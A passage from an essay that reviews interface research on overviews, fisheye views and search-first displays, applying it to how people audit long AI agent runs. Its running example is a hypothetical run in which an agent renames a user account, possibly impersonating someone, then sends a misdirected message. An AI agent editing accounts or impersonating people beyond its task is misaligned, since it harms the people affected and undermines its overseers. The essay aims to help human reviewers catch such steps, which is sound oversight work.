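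None of the experiments described here compared an overview with a search box either. The omission is striking in the map study, because its software already had most of what a search box needs. People entered their answers in a text field linked to a list of every label on the map. If choosing a label had also moved the map to that place, they could have typed "Ione", looked just north of it and found the park. This search-first approach would have suited all five tasks that named a place. It would have helped much less with finding the two biggest national parks, because that task gave people no name to type.

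## Experiments with long documents and source code

An agent run is mostly text, so experiments on how people read documents and programs are closer to a reviewer's work than experiments with maps. *Reading of Electronic Documents* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2001) compared three ways of showing a journal paper on a screen. *Reading Patterns and Usability in Visualizations of Electronic Documents* (Hornbæk and Frøkjær, 2003) used logs of the same sessions to work out which parts of each paper people had on the screen and for how long.

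### Three ways to show a journal paper

Twenty computer science students in Copenhagen read six papers on object-oriented software, each 8 to 14 printed pages long. Every student used three programs:

- The linear program showed the paper as ordinary scrolling text.
- The overview+detail program showed the same text beside a narrow pane containing the whole paper. Headings in the pane stayed readable, while everything else shrank to fit. Clicking on the pane moved the text to that place.
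- The fisheye program showed a single column in which only the abstract, the headings and the first and last paragraphs of each section were readable. The rest stayed tiny until the student clicked on it, so a paper started at about a quarter of its normal length.

The students did two kinds of task with each program. For the essay task, they read a paper, gave it back, and wrote a page on its main ideas and a page of comments. They then answered six unannounced questions about the paper, which measured incidental learning, or what people pick up without looking for it. For the other task, they kept the paper on the screen and answered six specific questions about it, such as how structural inheritance differs from behavioural inheritance. Hornbæk graded the essays and the answers to the specific questions from 0 to 4 without knowing which student had written them or which program the student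 had used.

| Average result | Linear | Fisheye | Overview+detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay grade (0 to 4) | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.47 |
| Unexpected questions answered correctly (out of 6) | 4.20 | 3.42 | 4.58 |
| Reading time before the essay | 44.4 min | 37.4 min | 44.5 min |
| Grade for a specific question (0 to 4) | 1.99 | 2.04 | 2.08 |
| Time for a specific question | 5.9 min | 6.6 min | 7.1 min |

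The students wrote better essays with the overview, after the same amount of reading. Nineteen of the 20 preferred the program with the overview, most often because it showed the paper's structure and headings.

The essay result is less certain than it looks, because the students also graded a sample of the answers, including their own, and their essay grades did not differ significantly between the programs (2.53 with the overview, 2.35 with the linear program and 2.32 with the fisheye). Hornbæk and Frøkjær couldn't explain the better essays from the reading logs, but they suggest that the overview pane helped people organise and remember the text, or that people tried harder with a program they liked.

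If the benefit is real, it would matter most to a reviewer who has to write an account of a whole run. It wouldn't show that the overview should come first, because the overview pane stayed beside the text throughout.

Two older experiments they describe come closer to testing an opening screen. Dee-Lucas and Larkin gave people a physics text of about 2,000 words. Some people also had an overview, which was never on the screen with the text, and they remembered more of the topics than people who read the text straight through. Páez and colleagues tested almost exactly "overview first, zoom" applied to text. They fitted a whole document on one screen, with larger type for the title, headings and key sentences, and let people zoom in to read. In a test with 36 people, this did no better than a hypertext version in speed, satisfaction or memory.

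Readers can also make their own overview. In 30 of the 59 essay tasks, the student began by scrolling through the entire paper in less than 30 seconds, and this happened about equally often with all three programs. The papers averaged 17 screens, so scrolling through an average agent run of 120 screens at the same pace would take about three and a half minutes. It would probably also be less useful, since a run has no figures or section headings.

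### Reading on after finding the answer

On the specific questions, people took 20% longer with the overview than with the linear program, and their answers were no better. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had expected the overview to make people faster.

People found a passage that answered the question about equally quickly with all three programs. In 54 of the 120 questions they answered with the overview, they got there by clicking on the pane. After finding the answer, they went on to read other parts of the paper in 48% more of the tasks with the overview than with either of the other programs. This further reading lasted 2.4 minutes on average with the overview, compared with 1.6 with the linear program. In about a quarter of cases, it began with a click on the overview. Hornbæk and Frøkjær think the pane drew people's attention and led them to read more than they strictly needed to.

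The extra reading time is wasted when there is one answer and the reader already has it. For example, a reviewer looking for the command that renamed an account doesn't benefit from reading for two more minutes after finding it.

But two of the six questions on each paper had answers in more than one place, and people found some of these through the extra reading. They found an average of 1.16 answering passages per question with the overview and 1.05 with the linear program, a difference of about 10%. That figure understates the effect, because most questions had only one passage to find. If the whole difference came from the third of questions with more than one passage, people found roughly one extra passage for every two of those questions with the overview, and one for every seven with the linear program.

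The extra passages didn't raise anyone's grade, probably because they mostly repeated the answer. But a second error in an agent run can change the conclusion. A reviewer who works backwards from the end of the Alex Turner run finds the misdirected message first, and it looks like a good explanation for the failure. If they stop there, they miss the renaming, which came earlier and is probably the decisive error. In that case, the extra 20% of time would be worthwhile.

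An auditor who finds nothing also needs to know whether they have looked everywhere. *Image Browsers*, a technical report by Plaisant, Carr and Shneiderman, gives the example of a pathologist checking a tissue sample under magnification. If the sample is in two separate pieces and the screen shows only the magnified view, the pathologist may never see the second piece. The report suggests marking on the overview which areas the user has already examined. This is design advice rather than an experimental result, but the marks would show an auditor what remains unread.

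### Text that starts out hidden

With the fisheye program, students read a paper for an essay about 16% faster, saving seven minutes on average. They opened an average of 90% of the sections, so the time saved probably didn't come from leaving sections closed. Six of the 20 students used a command that opened everything at once in at least one task.

People using the fisheye still gave less attention to the sections they opened. Hornbæk and Frøkjær compared the same passages across the three programs and found that those the fisheye initially hid were readable on the screen for about 30% less time with the fisheye. People using it also answered about one fewer of the six unexpected questions correctly than with the overview, and 0.8 fewer than with the linear program.

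Nine students wrote that they disliked depending on an algorithm to decide what was readable, but their distrust doesn't seem to have protected them. Hornbæk and Frøkjær suggest that people assumed the hidden text was unimportant and didn't reconsider once they could read it.

Part of the 30% may come from how the logs measured reading. They recorded which text was readable on the screen, not where people looked. A paragraph in the linear program counted as soon as it scrolled into view, while a hidden paragraph in the fisheye program counted only once somebody had opened it. But the worse results on the unexpected questions suggest that people did read less thoroughly with the fisheye program.

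The algorithm also chose fairly well which passages to keep readable. People using the other two programs spent longer on those passages than on the ones the fisheye hid. This makes sense for journal papers, whose authors tend to put their main points at the beginning and end of a section. Agent runs aren't written to be skimmed this way. A display that kept the agent's messages readable and folded away its commands would have shown dozens of messages saying the agent was waiting for Alex Turner and hidden the command that caused the trouble.

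A reviewer using such a display might well open every command and still overlook the renaming. So a log showing that the reviewer opened every step would be weak evidence that they had checked each one.

Hornbæk and Frøkjær recommend the fisheye mainly for work under time pressure, such as judging whether a document is worth reading properly. Someone with hundreds of agent runs could use it to choose which ones to read, then read those with no text collapsed.

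### Search combined with a table of contents

The students in Copenhagen could also type a word and see every occurrence turn red, including in the overview pane. Five of them gave this as a reason for liking the overview. Hornbæk and Frøkjær worded some questions to be more useful for such a search than others, but they reported results for all the questions together, so their averages don't show how much the search helped.

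SuperBook, a program from the research company Bellcore, relied on search much more heavily. It showed a book's text beside an expandable table of contents. When a reader typed a word, SuperBook highlighted it in the text and displayed the number of matches beside each entry in the table of contents. Readers could then open the most promising chapter and see how many matches each of its sections had.

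Egan, Remde and Gomez (1989), in *Formative Design-Evaluation of SuperBook*, tested successive versions of SuperBook against a 562-page printed statistics text. The first tests showed which strategies worked for readers, and the designers made those strategies easier to use in the second version, which also responded much faster. With the final version, made for ordinary PC screens, students answered search questions about 25% faster and 25% more accurately than with the printed book. The same group's companion paper, *Behavioral evaluation and analysis of a hypertext browser* (1989), reports that students also wrote better essays when they could consult SuperBook rather than the printed text.

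The comparison with paper can't show whether the search or the table of contents was responsible. *Better Things for Better Chemistry Through Multi-Media*, by Lesk, Egan and colleagues, describes a later experiment by the same laboratory that gives a little more information. Three groups of 12 chemistry students used 1,000 articles from a chemistry journal. One group had the printed journal, another had SuperBook, and the third had Pixlook, a program that searched the full text, listed the titles of matching articles and showed pictures of their pages.

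Both computer groups did much better than the paper group when students didn't know which article to read. In one task, students had to find the calculated length of a particular chemical bond without being told which article contained it. Most students with the printed journal gave up on more than half of such questions, while fewer than 10% of the students with computer search gave up. But when students knew from the question which article to read, everyone took about five minutes to find the fact, and SuperBook's highlighting of search terms gave its users no apparent advantage.

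Pixlook had no table of contents with match counts, so search with a plain list of results seems to have been enough to produce much of the gain. The comparison doesn't cleanly test what the table of contents added, because the programs also differed in how they displayed the articles and in whether search terms had to occur in the same paragraph or just in the same article. Lesk and colleagues also give the main results for the two computer groups together.

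Another task was more like an audit. Students got an issue of the journal and a list of eight topics, four of which appeared in it, and had to say which ones. The paper and computer groups scored about equally, but students with paper mostly missed topics that were there, while those with computer search mostly reported articles as relevant when they weren't. An auditor who searches an agent's run for words like "password" or "delete" might similarly get plenty of matches and flag too many harmless steps.

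SuperBook users also missed content that the program hid behind an icon. In the hardest task, they had to find a similar reaction in the journal to work out how to turn one chemical structure into another. Several found the right article but missed the answer because it was in a diagram they never opened. The fisheye readers, by contrast, opened most of what was hidden from them.

Match counts could mislead a reviewer of the Alex Turner run. Most matches for the name would come from the long wait, so starting with the part that has the most matches would put the reviewer in the wrong place. Counts would work better if the search covered only the two actions that changed something.

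### Keeping related text in view

Fishnet, a web browser by Baudisch, Lee and Hanna, combined search with a fisheye view. It compressed the parts of a web page outside the area the user was reading, but kept the search terms there highlighted and large enough to read, so the user could see matches elsewhere on the page without scrolling. In 2004, Baudisch and colleagues tested it against an overview and an ordinary linear view. According to *Evaluating a Fisheye View of Source Code* (Jakobsen and Hornbæk, 2006), Fishnet helped with some search tasks, depending on how the page was organised, but only 3 of the 13 participants preferred it.

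Jakobsen and Hornbæk used a less crude test than word matching to decide which parts of a computer program belong together. Their display gave half of its height to the lines the programmer was reading and the other half, above and below, to lines from elsewhere in the file. The software chose those lines by giving each one a degree of interest, which was a fixed score for the type of line minus points for its distance from the lines being read. Distance depended partly on the nesting of the program and partly on meaning. If the lines being read used a method (a named block of code), the line that declared the method counted as close, wherever it was in the file.

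Sixteen people, nine of them professional programmers, did nine tasks with this display and nine with a linear one. Both displays had an overview pane at the side, so the experiment tested the effect of adding related lines to an existing overview.

| Task | Linear | Fisheye |
|---|---|---|
| Find a certain line in a named method | 32.3 s | 30.5 s |
| Find the last method called in a named method, then look up what it returns | 39.9 s | 33.8 s* |
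| Check whether two variables are protected from outside use | 80.7 s | 96.8 s |
| Count how many methods or variables used in a passage the same file declares | 92.1 s | 61.1 s* |
| Work out which blocks of code enclose a line, or where a block ends | 43.9 s | 50.5 s |
| All tasks | 55.2 s | 49.8 s* |

*Significantly faster than the linear display.

Accuracy was about the same, at 91% with the fisheye and 89% without it. The largest gain was in the counting task, which took a third less time with the fisheye. The paper reports this as 51% faster, but 51% is how much longer people took with the linear display. With the linear display, people had to find a declaration, return to the passage to see which name came next, and search again. With the fisheye, 12 of the 16 people could read most of what they needed without moving from the passage.

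The display helped much less when people had to scroll through a file to find something. The lines around the edge kept changing as they scrolled, which some people found confusing. How well the display worked also depended on the scores its designers had chosen. They gave the brace that closes a block of code only 2 points, compared with 30 for the line that opens one, so the display tended to leave closing braces out, and people were significantly slower at finding them.

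Jakobsen and Hornbæk conclude that lines connected to the passage being read were more useful than lines that scored highly because of their type. In an agent run, the earlier steps that led to a suspicious one might likewise be more useful than a fixed list of "important" steps.

None of this would have told the programmers where to start. In the counting task, the question gave them the method's name and line numbers. The experiment therefore tests what to show after a search has succeeded, which is the middle part of the search-first pattern. Software can also find connections more reliably in a program than in an agent run, because a method and its declaration share an exact name. In the agent run, a mistaken belief about who Alex was links the renaming to the misdirected message.

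### How far an overview can shrink a run

The journal papers were short compared with agent runs. On average, they were 17 times as long as the text visible at once, an overview-to-document ratio of 1:17. Hornbæk and Frøkjær thought this kind of overview would probably become less useful beyond about 1:25. They took that figure from *Image-Browser Taxonomy and Guidelines for Designers* (1995), but in it Plaisant, Carr and Shneiderman recommend a magnification of less than 20. A year later, Shneiderman allowed up to 30.

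These numbers are rules of thumb. Plaisant and colleagues say theirs comes from experience and that no validated guidelines exist. According to the technical report, it comes from their work on browsing pathology samples, where a view of intermediate size became useful beyond 1:20. At higher ratios, the overview alone could hinder browsing.

A shrunken picture of text might fail in this range because the words become too small to read. Suppose the overview is 1,000 pixels high and a full screen holds 40 lines. At a ratio of 1:25, the overview has to fit 1,000 lines, so each line is one pixel high. Readers can still see the length of a line or the colour of a highlighted one.

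The average agent run fills 120 screens, so its ratio is 1:120, nearly five times the limit of 25, and each pixel has to represent five lines. A run of 1,000 tool calls, at 2,000 tokens each, would fill about 3,000 screens, and each pixel would have to represent three screens. To keep each magnification below 20, a designer would need one intermediate view for the average run and two for the longer one.

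*A Design Space for Visualization with Large Scale-Item Ratios* (Solen and Munzner, 2024) classifies the ways 54 examples handle such ratios. The ratio compares the largest scale in a display with its smallest item, which is a useful way to think about a bad step. If the step is one command in a long run, fitting the whole run on the screen isn't enough, because the overview also has to make that command visible. A coloured mark can do this at almost any ratio, as the pulsing rings did in the map experiment by Jakobsen and Hornbæk.

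The limit doesn't carry over directly to a written summary. A picture shrinks everything by roughly the same factor, so all of it becomes unreadable together, whereas a summary keeps some details and drops the rest. A reader can therefore understand a 500-word summary equally well whether it describes 5,000 words or 500,000.

The headings in the Copenhagen overview stayed readable, so it was already partly a written overview. Hornbæk and Frøkjær were unsure whether people gained anything from the unreadable text between the headings. They also noted that the design could handle documents of any length if the number of headings stayed about the same. For an agent run, software would have to write the headings.

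One limit of written summaries is the amount of text each line has to cover. If a summary has 20 lines, each linked to its part of the run, a line covers about 3,000 words of an average run, or six screens. A reviewer can read that in a quarter of an hour. In the run of 1,000 tool calls, each line would cover 75,000 words, which is more than an average run. The reviewer would then need a summary of that part too, much as the user of a large map needs an intermediate view.

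The other limit is that a summary can leave out a step, such as the renaming of an account, and give readers no sign that anything is missing. In a picture, a step that shrinks to a fraction of a pixel still has a place, and a reader who zooms in there will find it. A summary can omit a step at any ratio, even in a run of ten steps, and the risk depends on how well its writer, human or machine, can tell which steps matter.

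## Search first, step by step

Designers can avoid the trouble with overviews by having the user search first. In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand*, van Ham and Perer (2009) proposed a design in which the user starts by searching for one item, the focal item. The software then shows the surrounding items that it scores as most interesting, and the user can widen the view from there. They made the design for graphs, which are collections of linked items. Their test case was a graph of US court decisions linked by citations.

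### Two arguments against opening with an overview

Van Ham and Perer argue that many users have questions about only a small part of a collection. A fraud analyst usually wants to understand the connections of one suspicious bank account, and a programmer wants to know which parts of a program depend on the code they are about to change. An overview mostly shows these people things they didn't ask about. A social scientist looking for cliques in a social network does need an overview, because that question is about the whole network.

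The experiment with journal papers gives this some support, since the overview slowed students down on specific questions without improving their answers.

The other argument for searching first is practical. In a picture of a very large graph, so many links cross that people struggle to follow any one of them. Software can simplify the picture by merging items into clusters, but then users often can't tell what a cluster stands for. Sometimes nobody can make the picture, because the dataset is too large to send to the user's computer or privacy rules prevent the designers from seeing all of it.

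The argument about computing is weaker than it looks. Van Ham and Perer's system loads the entire graph into a server's memory and scores the general importance of every item before anyone searches, so someone still needs access to all the data. The design mainly saves work for the user's device, which receives only a small part of the graph at a time. The average agent run is well under a megabyte of text, so loading all of it is not a problem for the device. The argument about what users want to know applies better to agent runs.

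### Search

In the search stage, the user picks the focal item. In the court system, the user types some words, gets a list of matching cases and drags one onto the main part of the screen. The list also shows roughly how many other cases surround each result, so users can avoid a case with no links.

Van Ham and Perer point out that earlier work on this kind of display had largely ignored how users find their starting point. Besides typing, they allow users to narrow the collection by attributes such as price, or to select an item from a simplified picture of the collection, such as a scatterplot. A scatterplot of the whole collection is an overview, so their pattern is less opposed to overviews than its name suggests.

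### Show context: scoring the surroundings

A user learns little from the focal item alone, but showing everything connected to it may be too much. A case in the court graph has about 20 links on average, and some have thousands, so the software has to select which ones to show.

It does so with degree of interest, a score that Furnas (1986) introduced in *Generalized Fisheye Views* for showing large structures on small screens. Furnas took the idea from a well-known poster of the United States as a New Yorker sees it. The poster shows Midtown Manhattan street by street, New Jersey as a patch of colour across the Hudson, and the rest of the country as a few landmarks such as Chicago and the Rocky Mountains. Places appear on the poster if they are close or important.

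People's knowledge often has the same pattern. When Furnas asked people in Texas and New Jersey to list ten states that a newly arrived child should know about, both groups named big states such as New York and California. The Texans also tended to name Arkansas, while the New Jerseyans tended to name Connecticut.

Furnas expressed this as a subtraction:

DOI(x|y) = API(x) − D(x,y)

Here y is the item the user is looking at and x is any item in the collection. API, or "a priori importance", is how important x is regardless of what the user is looking at. D is the distance between x and y. The software shows as many of the highest-scoring items as fit.

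For example, Furnas gave a line of a computer program less importance the more deeply it was nested inside other blocks of code. A programmer looking at one line sees the loop that contains it, the branch that contains the loop, and so on up to the start of the program. An ordinary window would show only the dozen or so lines before and after. Jakobsen and Hornbæk based their display of related source code on the same score.

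Furnas tested such views by showing 20 people two places in an unfamiliar classification of plants and asking which came first. They were right 52% of the time with two ordinary views, which is hardly better than guessing. They were right 64% of the time with one ordinary view and one fisheye view, and 75% with two fisheye views. Furnas acknowledges that the fisheye views almost certainly did better simply because they included the structural information needed to answer the question. The test shows that people can use such views to work out where they are in a collection, but not that the score selects the items people need for other tasks.

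Van Ham and Perer added a term for what the user had searched for:

DOI(x|y,z) = API(x) + UI(x,z) + D(x,y)

- API(x) is still the general importance of x. In the court graph, it is higher for Supreme Court decisions and for decisions that many others cite.
- UI(x,z), or "user interest", is how well x matches z, the search that led the user to the focal item. After a search for "religion AND discrimination", other cases containing those words get extra points.
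- D(x,y) depends on the number of links between x and the focal item y. Van Ham and Perer write a plus sign where Furnas has a minus, so this term has to count against distant items. Otherwise, the most distant items would score highest.

The new term uses the words that led someone to one item as a clue to which of its neighbours they care about. The software would otherwise discard this information. Each term has a weight, which users can change with sliders. Markovic (2014), in the lecture slides *Graph Drawing*, writes these weights as α, β and γ.

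Van Ham and Perer also give each link a "disinterest" value, and links with higher values count as longer. In the court graph, all links had the same value because the data contained no information about individual citations.

### Choosing the items that fit

Everything on the display has to connect, directly or through other displayed items, to the focal item. Comparing every possible connected set of items would take too long, so the software uses a greedy method, which takes the best item available at each point without planning ahead:

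1. Make the focal item the only candidate.
2. Move the candidate with the highest score onto the display.
3. Add that item's neighbours to the candidates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the display is full.

This is fast because the software only examines items next to those it has already chosen. But for the same reason, it can miss an important item that it could only reach through a dull one.

Suppose a graph has five items. The focal item, A, is linked to B, D and E, and C is linked only to B. An item loses one point for each link separating it from A, no item gets points for matching the search, and the display has room for three items.

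| Item | Links from A | Importance | Score | Importance after diffusion | Score after diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Without diffusion, the software displays A and then chooses between B, D and E. It adds D, then E, which fills the display. C has the highest score in the graph, but it never becomes a candidate because the software never adds B. Displaying A, B and C would have given a total score of 7 instead of 3.

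Van Ham and Perer's solution is to let importance spread along the links, which they call diffusion. If f is the diffusion factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the formula for links of equal length is:

APIdiff(x) = the larger of API(x) and f × (the highest APIdiff among x's neighbours)

An item keeps its own importance or takes a fraction of its most important neighbour's, whichever is higher. The term for user interest spreads in the same way. (In the full formula, the software also divides each neighbour's value by the disinterest of the link, so less importance spreads along a dull link. Van Ham and Perer require only that disinterest be above zero. If it fell below f, however, two neighbours could keep raising each other's scores for ever.)

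With f at 0.5, B's value becomes 5, half of C's 10, and A's becomes 2.5, half of B's. D and E keep their own values. The software now chooses B after A, which makes C a candidate, and then chooses C. The display shows A, B and C, with B included only because it leads to C.

In this graph, B ranks above D only if the diffusion factor f is above 0.3. The effect also fades with distance. If a second dull item stood between B and C, B would get only a quarter of C's importance, and the display would show A, D and B, but not C. A higher factor would spread importance further, but it would also fill more of the display with dull items that only lead to important ones.

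### Expand on demand

The user can click on any item to bring in its most interesting hidden neighbours, a few at a time. Without this limit, opening a famous case in the court graph could add thousands of other cases to the screen. Each item shows how many neighbours it has, and fading lines lead from it towards some of the hidden ones.

The software also highlights up to four directions that lead to the hidden items with the highest scores. In the example with two dull items before C, the best direction would lead from B towards C, so the user could still find C with a couple of clicks.

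These marks address a problem that also affects overviews, which may list many items without showing which are worth opening. *GUDIE* (Silva, Aparício and colleagues, 2021) describes how bank fraud analysts expand a graph without such guidance. They add the neighbours of an interesting item, remove the irrelevant ones, and repeat until they have enough context to judge the case. They usually have less than five minutes for the whole review.

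But the marks use the same score as the display. If the score is too low for some kind of item, the display will leave those items out and the marks won't point to them either.

### Four searches in US case law

The court graph contained every US federal court decision, over 300,000 in all, with about 3.3 million citations. On a laptop, a search took about 15 seconds, and producing the context took up to 3 seconds. Van Ham and Perer describe four searches.

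An analyst who wants important related cases searches for "religion AND discrimination" and picks a 1980 decision about the Texas State Board of Barber Examiners as the focal case. The display shows three relevant Supreme Court decisions. One of them, McDonnell Douglas v. Green, doesn't match the search and has no direct link from the focal case. It appears because it is a Supreme Court decision that many other cases cite. Showing everything within two links of the focal case would have put 2,345 cases on the screen.

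Another analyst wants to know why an asylum case about forced abortion cites a decision about stock manipulation. The display shows two other abortion cases that cite the same decision. The analyst reads their rulings and works out that the citation concerns how far government bodies can interpret the law and set rules retroactively.

The search for "American flag" displays 25 cases, which fall into groups, including cases about damaging flags and about making students salute them. The display also includes cases about freedom of expression that don't involve flags but matter to the arguments in those that do. So a search-first design can still give the user an overview, but only of one subject and only after the search.

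The search for "evolution" shows how context can expose a false match. The analyst wants cases about the biological theory and picks a recent one from the list. The display contains a cluster of cases about evolution and creationism, but it is seven links away from the chosen case. A closer look shows that the chosen case is about the "evolution of common law". A short extract of the text around the match would probably have revealed this sooner. Still, the example applies to agent runs, where a search for "delete" could find either a command that deleted files or a sentence where the agent promised not to delete any.

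Van Ham and Perer call all this "anecdotal evidence" and say that long-term field studies with experts should confirm it. They did no experiment with users. The analysts seem to be fictional, since they call the four searches potential usage scenarios and mention no lawyer who tried the system. They also don't say how many other searches they tried, or how many of those produced a useless display.

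The sliders are another reason for caution. In the searches for "American flag" and "evolution", the analyst uses them to give more weight to matching words. For "evolution", the analyst also gives less weight to distance. Without these changes, the cluster seven links away might not have appeared. A real user would have to know which sliders to move before seeing the result.

Van Ham and Perer doubt that an analyst could have made some of these discoveries with the text search tools of the time. This is plausible for McDonnell Douglas, which a search for the same words would have missed. But a lawyer might have found such a well-known case by following citations or asking a colleague. Only a comparison with people using an ordinary legal database could settle the question.

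A related system, *TreePlus* (Lee and colleagues, 2006), adds a little evidence. It had already let users start from one item and expand the graph, under the slogan "plant a seed and watch it grow". Lee and colleagues ran a controlled study with 28 people, and they presented the approach as a complement to overviews rather than a replacement.

Perer later helped build SaNDVis, a tool for finding experts within a large company. *Unearthing People from the SaND* (Perer, Guy and colleagues, 2011) describes how it works. Users type a topic and see the 25 people who match it best, with the connections between them. Charts beside the graph show how many of them work in each country and division. *SaNDVis* (Perer and Guy, 2012) reports that over 1,800 people used the tool during more than 12 months. This shows that the approach is workable, but not that it works better than an overview or a plain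 list of names.

### What the display hides

Van Ham and Perer admit that users of the design can find it hard to orient themselves, because they see only the surroundings of one item and not where these lie in the whole. They suggest adding labels at the edge of the display that, like road signs, give the distance to well-known cases.

Heavily cited cases also crowd the display, including some about court procedure that may be of little legal interest. The most cited cases have over 3,600 citations, but Van Ham and Perer stopped giving extra points beyond 1,600. That reduces these cases' lead, though they still get the highest possible citation score. An agent run could have the same problem if the score rewarded steps with many connections, since a step that opens a central file may connect to half the run without being a mistake.

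Users see which items the software selected, but not why. They also have trouble checking a particular link, such as whether one case cites another, because the software adds cases by score and may leave out the one they want. Van Ham and Perer suggest also letting users search for specific connections. Later designs address several of these problems.

Hiding items may also affect users in ways that the four searches couldn't reveal. The students who read journal papers in a fisheye view gave less attention to text that an algorithm had hidden, even after they opened it. They could at least scroll past the shrunken text, whereas a display of 25 court cases leaves out more than 99.9% of the collection.

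Some items are interesting for reasons the score ignores. Furnas noticed that newspapers mostly printed local stories and important ones from far away, but also printed human-interest stories from almost anywhere. Similarly, a bad step in an agent run could be an ordinary type of action with few connections and none of the words the reviewer searched for.

### When the user has nothing to search for

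All four court searches began with the user typing search terms and picking a case from the results. This design offers little help to someone who doesn't know what to type.

McNamara, Hederman and O'Sullivan (2026), in *The Initial Exploration Problem in Knowledge Graph Exploration*, analyse this problem for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. A newcomer doesn't know what such a graph contains, how its creators organised it or how to write a query. To type a search, the user must want something and be able to put it into words, and to follow links, they need an item to start from. Asking in plain language, even with the help of a language model, removes the need to learn a query language, but the user still has to know what to ask.

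McNamara and colleagues don't think an overview necessarily solves this. A picture that summarises millions of facts can overwhelm a newcomer, and its labels may be technical terms only experts understand. They want systems to show what a graph contains before the user has to do anything, for example with a short list of questions and answers chosen in advance.

Their argument is conceptual, and they have not yet tested it with users. It also concerns members of the public exploring an unfamiliar collection, often out of curiosity, whereas a reviewer who has read dozens of agent runs knows how they are organised and has a definite goal. But ready-made questions might work even better for agent runs, because the same questions apply to so many of them, such as which files the agent deleted, which accounts it changed, and whom it contacted.

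Other designers keep an overview for people without a search term. *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction* (2025), a graph of research findings, lets readers begin with a view of the whole field and expand the categories that interest them. *OnSET* (2025) groups the contents of a knowledge graph into topics and suggests starting points within the topics a newcomer picks.

Even people who know what they want may not know what it is called. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five subject areas, and found that the probability of two people favouring the same word was below 20% in every area. A reviewer who suspects that an agent pretended to be someone else might search the Alex Turner run for "impersonate" and find nothing, because the log would record an edit to a user account. Search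 by meaning, which *OnSET* offers for knowledge graphs, could help. Commands are easier to find than events described in prose, because each command usually has a fixed name.

Users don't need a search term if something else supplies the focal item. Silva and colleagues describe fraud analysts who review cases that have already triggered an alert. *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (Pienta, Lin and colleagues, 2015) suggests that software for detecting unusual items could propose the starting point. In both cases, the user depends on the system to flag the right item.

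A reviewer who knows only that a run failed can also use the last step as the focal item. But the mistake may be much earlier. In an example by Huo and colleagues, a wrong decision at step 7 becomes visible at step 50. If the software linked each step only to the next, these two steps would be 43 links apart. With a diffusion factor of 0.5, less than a thousandth of a step's importance is left after ten links. Any connected display would also have to be an unbroken stretch of steps. To show the mistake beside the failure, the software would need links between steps that depend on each other.

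An auditor checking a run with no complaint, alarm or failure has no such starting point. They can search for likely kinds of trouble, but if nothing matches, they learn only that the run doesn't contain the words they typed.

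## Later designs that delay or skip the overview

Van Ham and Perer had users start with a search, but some experts may need neither a search box nor an overview. *Details-First, Show Context, Overview Last* (Luciani, Burks and colleagues, 2019) reversed the order of the mantra for researchers who simulate fluid flow.

### Fingers of salt water

Their data came from a 2016 visualisation contest. In each simulation, salt spreads from the top of a cylinder of pure water. The salty water is denser, so it sinks, forming long blobs called viscous fingers. Chance affects how the fingers form, so researchers run the simulation many times and compare the results. Each simulation follows 250,000 points over more than 120 time steps, and the whole collection has almost half a billion data points.

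Luciani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of overview. The first, a picture of the whole cylinder, tells experts little because they already know what the cylinder looks like, and so many points on one screen produce clutter. The second is a summary that compares the simulations, for example by their number of fingers. Experts want this summary, but nobody can compute it before deciding what counts as a finger.

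Fingers have no exact definition, but experts can recognise them. Luciani and colleagues worked with an expert over several weeks to turn this knowledge into a rule. The software joins neighbouring points into a finger if their salt concentration is above the average by more than a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the values vary). They chose this threshold by looking at the results. They also had to exclude the water next to the salt source, because it could merge all the fingers near the top into one. Every number in the summary depends on these choices, so the summary comes last.

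The finished tool shows three groups of views, from left to right:

- The details are a 3D view of the fingers at one moment and a movable slice for examining them closely.
- The context is a chart of the number of fingers over time, with tree diagrams that show fingers merging and splitting.
- The overview has one small chart per simulation, whose shape summarises properties such as the number of fingers and how often they merge.

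The views are linked, so clicking on a finger in a tree diagram highlights it in the 3D view.

An earlier version had followed the mantra by putting the overview first, but the expert always started with the fingers. Luciani and colleagues then gave the overview bold colours and showed the tool to a small group of other researchers. None started with the overview either. This is the most informative evidence in the paper, because everyone could see all the views and choose where to begin. But it shows only where experts like to start, not whether starting there helps them. In the map study by Hornbæk and colleagues, most people preferred the version that made them no faster.

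The expert, who is also a co-author, then carried out two analyses on a wall display almost 22 feet wide while the others took notes. In one analysis, the summary charts for four simulations looked alike. The expert opened one and found that its fingers had formed and merged quite differently from those in a simulation examined earlier. Two agent runs with the same number of edits and error messages could mislead a reviewer in the same way.

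Two fluid researchers used the tool and gave feedback. One, the co-author, repeatedly exclaimed "I want this!" The other, a senior researcher who studies turbulence around aircraft, wanted a similar system for his own work. Two groups of five or six people saw demonstrations and were also enthusiastic. They spent most of their time on the fingers and used the overview mainly to navigate.

The co-author also asked nine researchers who study fluids how they worked with their usual software, and observed them using it. None used an overview in everyday work. When they needed a summary, they made it after looking at the details, then picked out something interesting and went back to the details.

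### What an expert saves by skipping the overview

Luciani and colleagues defend their design by arguing that an overview of familiar data wastes an expert's time, an argument they take from a 2016 book on information theory by Chen and colleagues. In information theory, a message carries information only if the receiver couldn't have predicted it. An expert can predict what the overview will show, but still has to look at it and zoom in step by step. If this takes three steps of five seconds each, the expert loses 15 seconds and learns nothing, and someone who works on the same simulation for months loses that time repeatedly.

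The argument assumes that the expert's idea of the whole is correct. If something unexpected happened elsewhere in the data, an expert who goes straight to the usual place will miss it. Luciani and colleagues recommend starting with an overview if global changes are likely, if prior knowledge doesn't help, or if each search starts from scratch. They also say their approach is unsuitable for novices.

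An experienced reviewer of agent runs knows what runs generally look like, but not what happened in a run they have just opened. In the Alex Turner run, they would learn from an overview that the agent spent most of its time waiting. The argument that an overview isn't worth the effort fits better if they have already read fifty attempts at the same task and know where agents usually go wrong.

The point about summaries applies to more reviewers. A bad step can be as hard to define in advance as a finger. Before a team can chart suspicious steps across hundreds of runs, someone has to read some runs closely and decide what counts as suspicious.

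### Growing a display from one item

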